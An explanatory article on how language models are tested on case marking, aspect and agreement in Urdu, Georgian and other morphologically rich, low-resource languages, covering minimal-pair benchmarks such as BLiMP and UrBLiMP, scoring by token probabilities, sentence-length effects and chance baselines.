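# Testing language models on case marking and agreement in morphologically rich, low-resource languages

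## What are case, aspect and agreement, and how is a language model tested on them?

Many languages show who did what to whom by changing the forms of words. English mostly uses word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Latvian, Urdu and Georgian convey much of this information through endings and small particles instead. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from huge collections of writing in which English has by far the largest share, and most tests of their grammar also began with English. Linguists and computer scientists have since built tests for other languages to find out whether a model has learned rules that English barely has.

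### Words that change their form

Inflection means changing a word's form to mark grammatical information such as number, gender, case or tense. The English verb "drive" has five forms (drive, drives, drove, driven, driving), and none of them varies with gender. Urdu, the national language of Pakistan and an official language of India, makes more distinctions. In *The Structure of Urdu*, Butt gives the examples *chalati*, "drives", used when the driver is a woman, and two forms of "driven", the masculine *chalaya* and the feminine *chalayi*. *Kharidega*, "will buy", adds three endings to the verb *kharid*: one for a third-person singular subject, one for the future and one for the masculine.

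Adeeba and Bhatt (2025) point out in *A Paradigm Gap in Urdu* that an Urdu speaker who meets an unfamiliar verb can put it into the perfective, the imperfective, the future and so on, without learning each form separately. A good test of a model therefore has to measure more than its memory for common phrases.

### Case, agreement and aspect

Case is marking on a noun or pronoun that shows its role in the sentence. Comrie's *Alignment of Case Marking of Full Noun Phrases* gives the Latvian example *bērn-s zīmē sun-i* (child-NOMINATIVE draws dog-ACCUSATIVE), "the child is drawing a dog". The ending *-s* marks the one who draws, and *-i* marks what the child draws. English keeps this contrast only in pronouns, such as "we" and "us". Urdu puts its main case markers, including *ne* and *ko*, after the noun as short particles. The noun may also change before them, as when *larka*, "boy", becomes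 *larke* before *ne*. *Larke* is the oblique form, which nouns, pronouns and adjectives take before a case marker or other postposition.

Agreement means that one word takes a form that matches the gender, number or person of another. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) gives the English example "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep". The verb has to be "are" to match the plural "dogs", even though the singular "bedroom" is right next to it. In Urdu, adjectives also agree with nouns. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Urdu test sentences, gives the example *har mujasma bis fit uncha hai* (every statue twenty feet tall-MASCULINE is), "every statue is twenty feet tall". The adjective *uncha* is masculine to match *mujasma* ("statue"), so the feminine *unchi* would be a mistake.

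Aspect concerns how a verb presents an event: as completed (perfective), repeated (habitual) or under way (progressive). It is separate from tense, which places the event in time. Adeeba and Bhatt illustrate the difference with *vo pehron roya karta tha* (he for-hours cry do-HABITUAL was), "he used to cry for hours". If *karta* is replaced with the perfective *kiya*, the sentence is still about the past but is no longer acceptable Urdu. This construction doesn't allow the perfective, which is a rare exception, since Urdu verbs otherwise combine freely with every aspect.

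In Urdu, aspect also affects the nouns. Butt compares *Nadya gari chalati hai* (Nadya car drive-HABITUAL.FEMININE is), "Nadya drives a car", with *Nadya ne gari chalayi hai* (Nadya ERGATIVE car drive-PERFECTIVE.FEMININE is), "Nadya has driven a car". With the perfective verb, *ne* appears after Nadya's name and changes which noun, if any, the verb agrees with. English has no counterpart to this way of marking subjects.

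### Accusative and ergative marking

In "the child sleeps", the verb is intransitive, meaning it has a subject but no object. In "the child read the book", the verb is transitive because it has both. A language that marks case can group these three nouns, two subjects and one object, in different ways.

In an accusative system, the child has the same case in both sentences, and the book has a different one. English pronouns work this way, as in "he sleeps" and "he saw him". In an ergative system, the sleeping child has the same case as the book, and the child who reads has a different one, the ergative. If English pronouns followed the ergative pattern, "he saw him" would stay the same and "he sleeps" would become "him sleeps". Comrie gives an example from Hunzib, a language of the eastern Caucasus, in which *kid* means "girl". The word is plain *kid* both when the girl sleeps and when a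 boy hits her, while the word for the boy who hits her takes the ergative ending *-l*.

| System | "child" in "the child sleeps" | "child" in "the child read the book" | "book" | Languages, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (English nouns) | no marking | no marking | no marking | 98 |
| Accusative (Latvian) | nominative | nominative | accusative | 52 |
| Ergative (Hunzib) | absolutive | ergative | absolutive | 32 |
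| Tripartite (Hindi, in part) | nominative | ergative | accusative | 4 |

The counts are Comrie's and cover full nouns, not pronouns. The four languages missing from the table have another system, called active–inactive. The counts depend on some judgement calls because many languages mix systems. Hindi, for example, which is closely related to Urdu, is tripartite only in the perfective. In the imperfective it has accusative marking, but only on some objects, mainly definite and animate ones.

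Linguists call a language split-ergative when ergative marking appears only under certain conditions, as in Georgian. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) contrasts *bavshvi khatavs surats*, "the child draws a picture", with *bavshvma dakhata surati*, "the child drew a picture". The child is the subject of both sentences, but the noun is *bavshvi* in the present and *bavshvma* in the past, and the ending on "picture" changes too. The label "split-ergative" is open to argument, and Comrie classes Georgian as active–inactive because the subjects of some intransitive verbs, such as "yawn", take the same marking as the subject of "draw". Under either label, choosing the noun's ending requires knowing which verb form goes with it, which makes such sentences useful for testing.

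### Rich morphology and scarce text

Languages like these are "morphologically rich". Tsarfaty, Bareket and colleagues (2020), in *From SPMRL to NMRL*, apply the term to languages that express a lot of information through the structure of words, where English would use fixed word order or extra words. Their example is a six-word Hebrew sentence that takes nine words in English, "the boy made the book of the girl fall". Hebrew attaches "the" to the noun, marks the difference between boy and girl with an ending, and expresses "made fall" as a single verb. Written without vowels, that verb, *hpil*, looks the same as the Hebrew for "the elephant", so readers need the rest of the sentence to tell which is meant.

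Morphologically rich languages mark grammar in different ways. Turkish adds endings one after another, so a reader can split a word into its parts fairly easily, whereas Hebrew fuses the parts. Urdu's case particles are separate words, which makes them even easier to spot. These languages share a statistical problem. When a verb or noun has many forms, each form appears less often in a given amount of text, and some may never appear.

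That matters more when text is scarce. A low-resource language has little digital text and few language-processing tools, however many people speak it. Urdu has more than 230 million speakers, according to *URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), but researchers still class it as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 research papers on such languages and found no agreed definition. The papers' criteria included poverty, political neglect, a shortage of experts and devices, and how little say a community has in the technology built for it. The most common criterion was a lack of data, especially text annotated by hand. One of the papers classes Quechua as low-resource while noting that millions speak it.

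Urdu fits this description. English accounts for 49.7% of websites whose language W3Techs (2026) could identify. Spanish and German account for about 6% each, leaving under two fifths for all other languages. Website counts are a crude estimate of a model's training data, but Adeeba and colleagues likewise report that multilingual models are often trained on far less Urdu than English. The treebank they used has 7,854 Urdu sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. Hindi has similar grammar, but they see limited direct use for a Hindi test in Urdu because the script is different and the vocabulary differs greatly.

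### Knowing the forms and doing the task

Some tests written in Urdu measure subject knowledge and comprehension rather than grammar. Tabassum and colleagues assembled 26,431 multiple-choice questions from Urdu question banks and school examinations, on subjects from physics to Islamic studies. Answering a physics question requires understanding Urdu and knowing physics, but not choosing between the masculine *uncha* and the feminine *unchi* to describe a statue. A student could therefore pass the exam despite getting every gender wrong when speaking Urdu, or fail it despite having flawless grammar.

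Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, including which words can combine into a valid sentence. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, for instance to reason, make requests or talk about what one sees. They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the two are also separate inside a language model. Either way, a test can target one of them, and case, aspect and agreement all belong to formal competence.

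The same paper concluded that models had come close to human level in formal competence, but that their functional competence remained patchy. The assessment of functional competence is now out of date, since it covered models only up to GPT-4. The conclusion about formal competence applied only to English, whose grammar requires little of what is described above.

### Comparing two sentences

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a poor way to test its grammar, because the question also tests functional competence and makes the model look worse at grammar than it is. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It could know the structure of the language as well as any other model and still be unable to answer.

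The alternative is to use the probabilities that a language model already computes. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Every string of words has a probability above zero, even if it is ungrammatical.

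A grammatical sentence can still have a low probability because of what it expresses. Hu and colleagues show this with eight strings made from "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", since people seldom have reason to write about several moons.

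The remedy is a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one grammatical property, one acceptable and one not. Hu and colleagues explain why this works by splitting a sentence's probability into the probability of its message, P(m), and the probability of putting that message into words with or without an error. Suppose errors occur with a small probability ε, and a writer could make any of K different errors at a given point. The correct sentence then has a probability of roughly (1 − ε) × P(m), and a version with one particular error has roughly (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m). The ratio of the two is roughly K/ε, which doesn't depend on how likely the message is.

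This only holds if both sentences really do have the same message. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by a single letter, yet most readers would take the faulty one to be about one moon. It is safer to leave the noun alone and alter the verb, as in a pair that Adeeba and colleagues use to introduce the method:

- The cat sleeps.
- \*The cat sleep.

The asterisk marks the unacceptable sentence. A model passes if it gives "The cat sleeps" the higher probability. One of their Urdu pairs tests case in the same way:

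- *Mujhe yeh blog post pasand aya* (to-me this blog post liking came), "I liked this blog post".
- \**Main yeh blog post pasand aya* (I this blog post liking came).

Urdu marks the person who likes something as the receiver of the feeling, so the pronoun has to be *mujhe* ("to me") rather than the plain *main* ("I"). The rest of the sentence and its evident intended meaning are the same with either pronoun.

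Some linguists find this too generous. People can judge a sentence on its own, and Leivada and colleagues have argued that a model which needs a comparison therefore differs from a human speaker. In their view, if probability reflected grammar, a probability cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that we shouldn't expect such a cut-off even from a model that knows the grammar, because messages vary so much in how probable they are. Their tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs support this, since the probabilities of unpaired good and bad sentences overlap heavily.

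The reply is convincing about the missing cut-off, but a pair still compares only two forms. A model can give the right form a higher probability than the wrong form in the pair, yet give some other wrong form a higher probability than both. Gallagher and Heyer guard against part of this problem in Georgian by supplying each noun in three cases, such as *bavshvi*, *bavshvma* and *bavshvs* for "child", and counting the model as correct only if the right form is the most probable of the three.

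## Why do benchmarks built for English miss most inflection?

A minimal pair can test any contrast that a language marks, but the researchers who first built such pairs in large numbers worked mainly on English, where singular and plural verbs provide a convenient contrast. Much of what later tests cover and omit results from that early focus on English.

### From one verb ending to 67,000 sentence pairs

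*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used English number agreement to test whether a neural network could learn grammar just by predicting text. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins", where a network that relies on nearby words may predict "are" because of "cabinets". Linguists call a misleading noun like this an attractor. The 2016 study tested LSTMs, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots. They learned a fair amount of grammar when the training targeted it directly, but made far more errors when they learned only by predicting text.

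Linzen and colleagues made their pairs by taking sentences from Wikipedia and changing the number of the verb. These sentences are natural, but the most informative constructions are rare in ordinary text, and other words in the sentence can reveal the answer. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen therefore wrote templates and filled them from a vocabulary of under 200 words. Besides verbs, they tested reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" and words such as "ever", which usually need a negative nearby. Templates gave them control over each sentence but made the sentences less varied. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) criticises such tests for using so few verbs that they can't show whether a model conjugates verbs correctly in general.

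Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used the same approach on a much larger scale in *BLiMP*. They surveyed syntax textbooks, chose 12 phenomena, or grammatical topics, and divided them into 67 paradigms. Each paradigm is one specific test with 1,000 sentence pairs built from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both members of a pair are equally odd. To check the pairs, 20 people judged five from each paradigm, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

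BLiMP soon became a standard test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes it in a general suite for comparing models. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its repetitive structures and implausible meanings but acknowledges how widely researchers use it.

### What the 67 paradigms cover

Of the 67 paradigms that Warstadt and colleagues list, 18, or just over a quarter, depend on inflection. Eight concern agreement between a noun and a word like "this" or "those", six concern agreement between subject and verb, two concern reflexive pronouns and two concern irregular verb forms. The division is not exact, since one of the other paradigms also contrasts two forms of a verb, as in "Stacy imagines herself praising this actress" and "Stacy imagines herself praises this actress". The rest deal with matters such as how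 English forms questions, which verbs can take an object and where "ever" can appear.

Even the figure of 18 overstates the coverage, because 15 of these paradigms test only singular against plural. All eight noun paradigms test the same rule, that "that" goes with "chair" and "those" with "chairs". Warstadt and colleagues vary whether the noun or the word before it changes, whether the noun is regular or irregular, and whether an adjective comes between them. These variations are useful because a model might know the rule only for neighbouring words, but they don't add any new kind of inflection.

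One paradigm covers gender by contrasting "Katherine can't help herself" with "Katherine can't help himself". The remaining two contrast verb forms such as "hid" and "hidden". Two other paradigms have "case" in their names, but no paradigm contrasts "he" with "him", even though English still marks case in pronouns like these.

Grammatical number in English was among the easier things for a model to learn. GPT-2 preferred the right sentence in 93.3% of the noun pairs and 89.0% of the subject–verb pairs, compared with 92.2% and 90.9% for individual people, though attractors lowered its accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 22 points. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the best models of the time "robustly encode basic facts of English agreement". That conclusion is limited to English, and Urdu marks several things that no pair in BLiMP can test.

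| What Urdu marks | Example | Closest contrast in BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Case on nouns | *Nadya ne gari chalayi hai*, "Nadya has driven a car", with *ne* after the driver's name | None |
| Oblique forms | *larka*, "boy", becomes *larke* before *ne* | None |
| Gender on verbs | *chalati hai*, "drives", for a woman, but *chalata hai* for a man | "herself" and "himself" |
| Agreement with the object | *Ali ne gari chalayi hai*, "Ali has driven a car", with a feminine verb because *gari*, "car", is feminine | Agreement with the subject, in number only |
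| Honorific plurals | *abbu aye hain*, "Father has come", with a plural verb out of respect | Plural verbs with plural subjects |

Replacing BLiMP's English words with Urdu ones wouldn't fill these gaps, because its design rules also exclude some of the needed tests. The two sentences in a pair must have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. The obvious way to test whether a model has learned that Nadya needs *ne* is to compare a sentence with *ne* to the same sentence without it, but those differ in length. A test could swap *ne* for another case marker, but that would test the choice between markers, not whether the model has learned that one is required.

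Warstadt and colleagues also avoided non-existent forms such as "breaked", because some models of the time had a fixed vocabulary of whole words and couldn't process them. That ruled out a direct test of whether a model overapplies a regular ending. Models that split words into pieces can process such forms.

Warstadt and colleagues chose English because it was the native language of the linguists who wrote the templates, and they said they expected versions of the benchmark in other languages to cover more phenomena.

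### Translating the English sentences

A quick way to test models in other languages is to reuse the English material. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) describes CLiMP, a Chinese counterpart of BLiMP that translates BLiMP's vocabulary and adds some words and features specific to Chinese. CLiMP covers nine phenomena, fewer than BLiMP, because Mandarin has less inflection than English. By the same reasoning, a language with more inflection than English needs tests for additional phenomena, which translation can't supply.

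Mueller and colleagues built CLAMS, a test set that extends Marvin and Linzen's English agreement sentences to French, German, Hebrew and Russian. Linguistically trained speakers of each language wrote a small grammar for it and translated the English words where they could.

Mueller and colleagues dropped much of the original test set. They left out sentences like "the author the farmers like smiles" because the other four languages don't let speakers omit the equivalent of "that". They dropped reflexives because the languages handle them so differently. French and German, for example, have the same third-person reflexive for singular and plural. They also dropped words like "ever", which have no equivalent in some of the languages. The seven remaining constructions, from "The author laughs" to "The farmer that the parents love swims", all test whether a verb is singular or plural.

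This procedure drops features that another language lacks, but it never adds tests for features that English lacks. Russian nouns take case endings and German articles change with case, so the translated sentences contain plenty of case marking, but no pair tests it. The software that Mueller and colleagues wrote can test agreement in person as well as number. For the French "I think", it can generate the correct *je pense* together with the incorrect *je penses*, *je pensons* and *je pensez*. But they used only third-person singular and plural in every language, to replicate the English test.

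Mueller and colleagues compared languages directly by training LSTMs on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Average accuracy was 77% in English, 83% in French, 85% in Russian, 88% in Hebrew and 90% in German. On sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", the German networks reached 81%, while the others scored between 52% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Mueller and colleagues had predicted that richer morphology would help, because endings give a learner frequent clues to sentence structure. They describe the support for this prediction as moderate.

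That comparison needed shared items, because with five unrelated tests, a higher score in German might only have meant that the German sentences were easier. But shared items don't remove every difference. Mueller and colleagues also tested multilingual BERT, a model that predicts missing words, and found that it did well in English and poorly in Hebrew and Russian. They had to skip any pair in which either verb form was missing from the model's vocabulary, so the sentences that counted weren't quite the same in each language.

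### Urdu tests of knowledge and reasoning

Many Urdu tests score performance on whole tasks rather than comparing sentences. In *Benchmarking the Performance of Pre-trained LLMs across Urdu NLP Tasks*, Tahir, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 17 language-processing tasks, using 22 datasets and 13.8 hours of speech. Specialised systems beat the general models on most tasks. Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, often did better than the larger GPT-3.5. Tahir and colleagues attribute this to richer language-specific data. These models are several generations old, but the result is still useful to someone choosing between a specialised system and a general one. It is harder to tell from a task score whether a model uses *ne* correctly, because the score combines grammar with everything else the task requires.

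*UrduBench* (Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning with 2,390 questions translated into Urdu from four English test sets, which cover school arithmetic, harder mathematics, common sense and elementary science. Four translation systems each produced a version, GPT-5.1 chose or combined the best parts, and native Urdu speakers made the final selection.

One of their examples shows how the grammar of an answer depends on the question. The English question "The sun is responsible for:" has four possible endings, including "flowers wilting in a vase". A system that translated this ending separately from the question produced *guldan mein phool murjha rahe hain*, "flowers are wilting in a vase", a complete sentence that doesn't fit the question. The corrected version is *guldan mein phoolon ke murjhane ka*, roughly "for the wilting of flowers in a vase". *Phool*, "flower", becomes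 the oblique plural *phoolon*, the verb becomes the noun-like *murjhane*, and *ka*, "of", links the phrase to "responsible".

A test of inflection should examine changes like these, but the translators have already made them. All four corrected endings finish with *ka*, so their form doesn't help or hinder the model, which needs only the fact that sunlight makes plants grow.

The scores on this set are also hard to interpret. Shafique and colleagues take the similar scores across models on the common-sense and science questions as a sign that this knowledge transfers fairly well to Urdu. But every model scored between 26.6% and 37.4% on the science set, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. Scores that low will be close together whatever makes the questions hard.

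UrduMMLU takes its questions from Urdu sources instead of using translations. About half of the 26,389 questions in its revised version came from examination papers without answer keys, so Tabassum and colleagues had two people answer each of these and kept only the questions where both gave the same answer. The best of 30 models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered 90.45% correctly when the instructions were in Urdu.

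Questions written in Urdu from the start cover different topics from those translated from English. With Urdu instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 97.36% on science and mathematics but 67.30% on the humanities, which include Urdu literature and Islamic studies. A translated English test has few such questions and could easily miss this gap. Tabassum and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since the humanities questions might also be harder or have less reliable answer keys.

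The model's task, however, is much the same as with translated questions. It receives a question and four labelled answers, and a program finds the label the model chose and compares it with the key. The correct answers average eight to ten characters, and an examiner has already put each one in the right form, so a model can reply "b" without producing any Urdu. It may need to understand some case markers to follow the question, but in a short exam question the subject-matter words are often enough to identify the topic. UrduMMLU includes questions on Urdu grammar, but answering a question about grammar is different from using grammar correctly.

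A low score is no more informative about inflection. With instructions in Urdu, 74.2% of the responses from BLOOMZ-3B, a small model, contained no usable answer, and its accuracy was 7.40%. Of the responses the program could read, 28.66% were correct, a little better than guessing. Qalb and Alif, two models adapted for Urdu, scored below 35%, but they may still handle agreement well.

Some reasoning tests get models to write Urdu. For the arithmetic questions in UrduBench, Shafique and colleagues also had models work through the problem in steps, and found that models that kept to Urdu more consistently tended to be more accurate. But the accuracy score depends on the final number, so a model could write *larka ne* instead of the correct *larke ne* in every step without losing marks.

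### The case for translated and task-based tests

Translated tests are still useful for comparing a model's performance across languages. MMLU-ProX, for instance, contains the same questions in 29 languages, so a model that scores lower in Urdu than in English has done worse on the same material. With exam questions from two different countries, a lower score could instead reflect a difference in the questions.

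Tabassum and colleagues compared UrduMMLU with the translated Urdu version of MMLU-ProX on nine shared subjects. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 93.6% of the mathematics questions correctly on UrduMMLU and 68.3% on MMLU-ProX, but it did slightly better on MMLU-ProX in economics. The two benchmarks contain different questions, and the typical MMLU-ProX question is almost three times as long, so Tabassum and colleagues don't draw conclusions about translation from the difference in scores.

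Comparability depends on good translation. Shafique and colleagues cite earlier findings that machine-translated tests, including a Spanish version of the knowledge test MMLU, contained enough errors to distort the results. They sensibly used human reviewers, although this makes a test slower and more expensive to produce.

Task-based tests are also closer to what many people want from a model. Someone who asks a chatbot about physics in Urdu needs the physics to be right, which minimal pairs can't test, and a verb with the wrong gender will seldom mislead them. Inflection matters more when someone asks for a letter, a translation or a summary, because the wording is a large part of the result. Tabassum and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format covers none of these tasks.

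AI companies also use knowledge tests to report on languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports multilingual results from two tests, GMMLU and MILU. GMMLU, or Global-MMLU, consists largely of translated MMLU questions, and MILU collects exam questions in Indian languages. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic notes that "Output quality varies by language", but choosing the right answer to an exam question gives little indication of how well a model writes in that language.

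## How is a model scored on a pair of sentences, and when does the score mislead?

Researchers can score a sentence from a model's token probabilities in several ways, and two of them can rank the sentences of a minimal pair in opposite orders for the same model.

### From token probabilities to accuracy

Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens soon produces tiny numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead. In a left-to-right model, the kind behind most chatbots, each probability depends only on the tokens before it. For a sentence *s* with *n* tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

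log P(s) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Because probabilities are below 1, their logarithms are negative, and a total of −30 is better than −40.

Perplexity uses the average per token instead of the total:

PPL(s) = exp(−log P(s) / n)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

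Masked models such as multilingual BERT learn by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides, so these formulas don't suit them. Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024), in *RuBLiMP*, a Russian collection of minimal pairs, use a common substitute called pseudo-perplexity. They hide one token, record the probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and repeat this for every token in the sentence:

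PPPL(s) = exp(−[log P(x₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(xₙ | all other tokens)] / n)

Pseudo-perplexity isn't based on a true sentence probability. If a word is split into three tokens, the model sees the other two while predicting each one, which can make a rare word look easy to predict. The method is also slow. Adeeba and colleagues needed about 10 hours to run a masked model on their Urdu pairs, compared with an hour and a half for a left-to-right model on the same hardware.

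Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence gets the better score. Adeeba and colleagues compare the sentences' perplexities. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), which tests agreement in 101 languages, compares their total probabilities. Because accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* also reports the average margin, log P(good) − log P(bad).

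### When one sentence is longer

Totals and averages can disagree when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. Some of the Urdu pairs do, because Adeeba and colleagues test the marker *ko* by deleting it:

- *Pahredar ne tamam majra Raja ko sunaya* (guard ERGATIVE whole incident Raja to narrated), "The guard narrated the whole incident to Raja".
- \**Pahredar ne tamam majra Raja sunaya* (guard ERGATIVE whole incident Raja narrated).

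Suppose that a model gave a pair of this kind the scores below. The figures are invented.

| Measure (invented example) | With *ko*, 10 tokens | Without *ko*, 9 tokens | Sentence chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −40.0 | −38.7 | Without *ko* (wrong) |
| Average per token | −4.0 | −4.3 | With *ko* (right) |
| Perplexity | 54.6 | 73.7 | With *ko* (right) |

The bad sentence's total probability is nearly four times that of the good one. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns of the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where comparing total probabilities can often result in choosing the shortest answer.

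The average gives the right answer here, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The totals differ by 1.3, and *ko* alone could account for the difference if the other nine tokens were equally probable in both sentences. In that case, leaving out *ko* would not have made any of them less likely. The average would improve only because *ko* is very common and therefore easier to predict than the words around it.

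*Under the Influence* (2026) reports a case like this in English. Words such as "ever" need a negative or similar word nearby, and adding that word makes the grammatical sentence longer. When scores were averaged over tokens, a model that should have failed the test passed it. Averages also depend on how the model splits words. The tokenizer in these experiments splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" whole, so averaging affects the two words differently for reasons unrelated to grammar.

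Another correction is to divide by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which removes the effect of word splitting but still adjusts for length. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) includes a milder penalty, which divides the total by ((5 + n)/6)^0.8. In the invented example, this penalty gives −19.2 with *ko* and −19.6 without it, so the good sentence still scores higher, but by less.

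One argument for leaving the total as it is comes from the derivation by Hu and colleagues described earlier, in which a correct sentence is more probable than a faulty version of the same message by a factor that doesn't depend on length. A model that had fully learned that *ko* is required would therefore give the sentence without it a very low probability, and one extra token wouldn't change the result. On this view, the total in the example exposes a real weakness in the model. The argument holds for a model that has learned the rule well, but many of the models in these tests have learned it only partly, and length can then decide the close cases.

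The simplest solution is to make both sentences in a pair the same length, as Taktasheva and colleagues do by editing them. Even then, the tokenizer may split one form of a word into more tokens than another, and Jumelet and colleagues found that models make more errors when the correct form has more tokens. When the sentences in a pair have to differ in length, reporting both measures at least shows which results depend on the choice of measure.

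### Scoring the sentence or the word

Another option is to score only the word that differs between the two sentences. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, a study of Basque, Hindi and Swahili, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) score everything from the critical word onwards. For "The teacher is good" and "The teacher are good", this means comparing the probabilities of "is good" and "are good", given "The teacher". Since both sentences begin the same way, this gives the same margin as comparing their total probabilities.

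Scoring a single word measures the model's choice at that word. Gallagher and Heyer prefer this method where possible, because a wrong word can affect the probabilities of later words in unknown ways. But in a left-to-right model, it works only if everything that determines the correct form comes before that word.

Comparing the probabilities of two noun forms can mislead in Georgian, because the noun can come before the verb that determines its case. In *bavshvma dakhata surati*, "the child drew a picture", the verb *dakhata* requires the ergative *bavshvma*, but a left-to-right model has to give *bavshvma* a probability before the verb appears. The nominative *bavshvi* can also start a Georgian sentence, and nominatives are much more common, so even a perfect model of Georgian could give *bavshvi* the higher probability, and it would be unfair to count this as an error.

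Gallagher and Heyer therefore score left-to-right models on whole sentences. If a model has learned the rule, *dakhata* should be much less likely after *bavshvi* than after *bavshvma*. The difference has to be large enough to outweigh the nominative's higher initial probability, so the test is still harder for the ergative. A masked model uses the verb as context when it predicts the noun, so it can be scored on the noun alone.

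Changing the later word instead avoids this difficulty. In Hindi, *ne* comes before the verb, so a left-to-right model already has it in context when it scores the verb. Kryvosheieva and Levy therefore keep the noun phrase fixed and compare a perfective verb with a habitual one. Adeeba and colleagues do the same in one Urdu test, replacing *sunaya*, "narrated", with the habitual *sunata*.

Jumelet and colleagues score whole sentences so that one method works both for pairs where the subject comes before the verb and for pairs where it comes after.

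Scoring a single word can give a very different result from scoring the whole sentence. XLM-RoBERTa large, a masked model, chose the correct nominative subject in 94% of one set of Georgian sentences when Gallagher and Heyer scored the word, but in only 48% when they scored the sentence. They computed the sentence score from left to right, and masked models aren't trained that way, which may explain much of the drop.

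### What guessing would score

A model that guesses will get about 50% of pairs right, or about a third of the Georgian sets, which have three forms each. On a test of 50 pairs, its score will fall between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, that range narrows to between 47% and 53%.

A score well below chance means that something makes the model systematically prefer the wrong sentence. Kryvosheieva and Levy found this in Hindi. Three of their sets of sentence pairs contain *ne* and need a perfective verb, and three lack *ne* and need a habitual one. Nearly every model scored above chance on all six sets, but multilingual BERT scored significantly below chance on the three with *ne* because it preferred the habitual verb whether or not it was grammatical.

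Testing sentences with and without *ne* revealed this. A model that always chose the habitual would score 100% without *ne* and 0% with it. Its 50% average would look like guessing, and a test that used only sentences without *ne* would make it look perfect.

The same can happen when a test offers three forms. The nominative is correct in 220 of the 370 Georgian tests, so a model that always chose it would score 59% even if it ignored the verb, well above the third expected from guessing. It would also fail every test that needs the ergative. Multilingual BERT came close to that, getting only four of 50 ergative subjects right (8%). Random guessing would score that low less than once in 10,000 attempts.

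Scores below chance don't always have an obvious cause. Adeeba and colleagues report that mT5-small, a multilingual model from Google, scored 27.4% on aspect and 29.8% on pairs that contrast a sentence with *ko* and one without it. The mT5 models learned to fill in missing stretches of text, not to predict whole sentences, so the low scores may reflect a poor fit with the scoring method as well as weak knowledge of Urdu.

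### Asking the model instead

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested three OpenAI models this way, including the ChatGPT of February 2023. It used 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57% of the time overall and did no better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They answered yes 75% of the time and often changed their answer when asked again.

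Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the same material. They wrote a matching partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all cases, except for sentences with one clause nested inside another, where people had also scored below chance.

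Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also prompted the models with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which asked for one of two letters. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except the oldest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, but two older models stayed near chance. The original result therefore depended partly on the wording of the question and the age of the models.

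In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected to using sentence pairs. Their objection doesn't apply to the repeated prompting, in which GPT-4 judged sentences one at a time.

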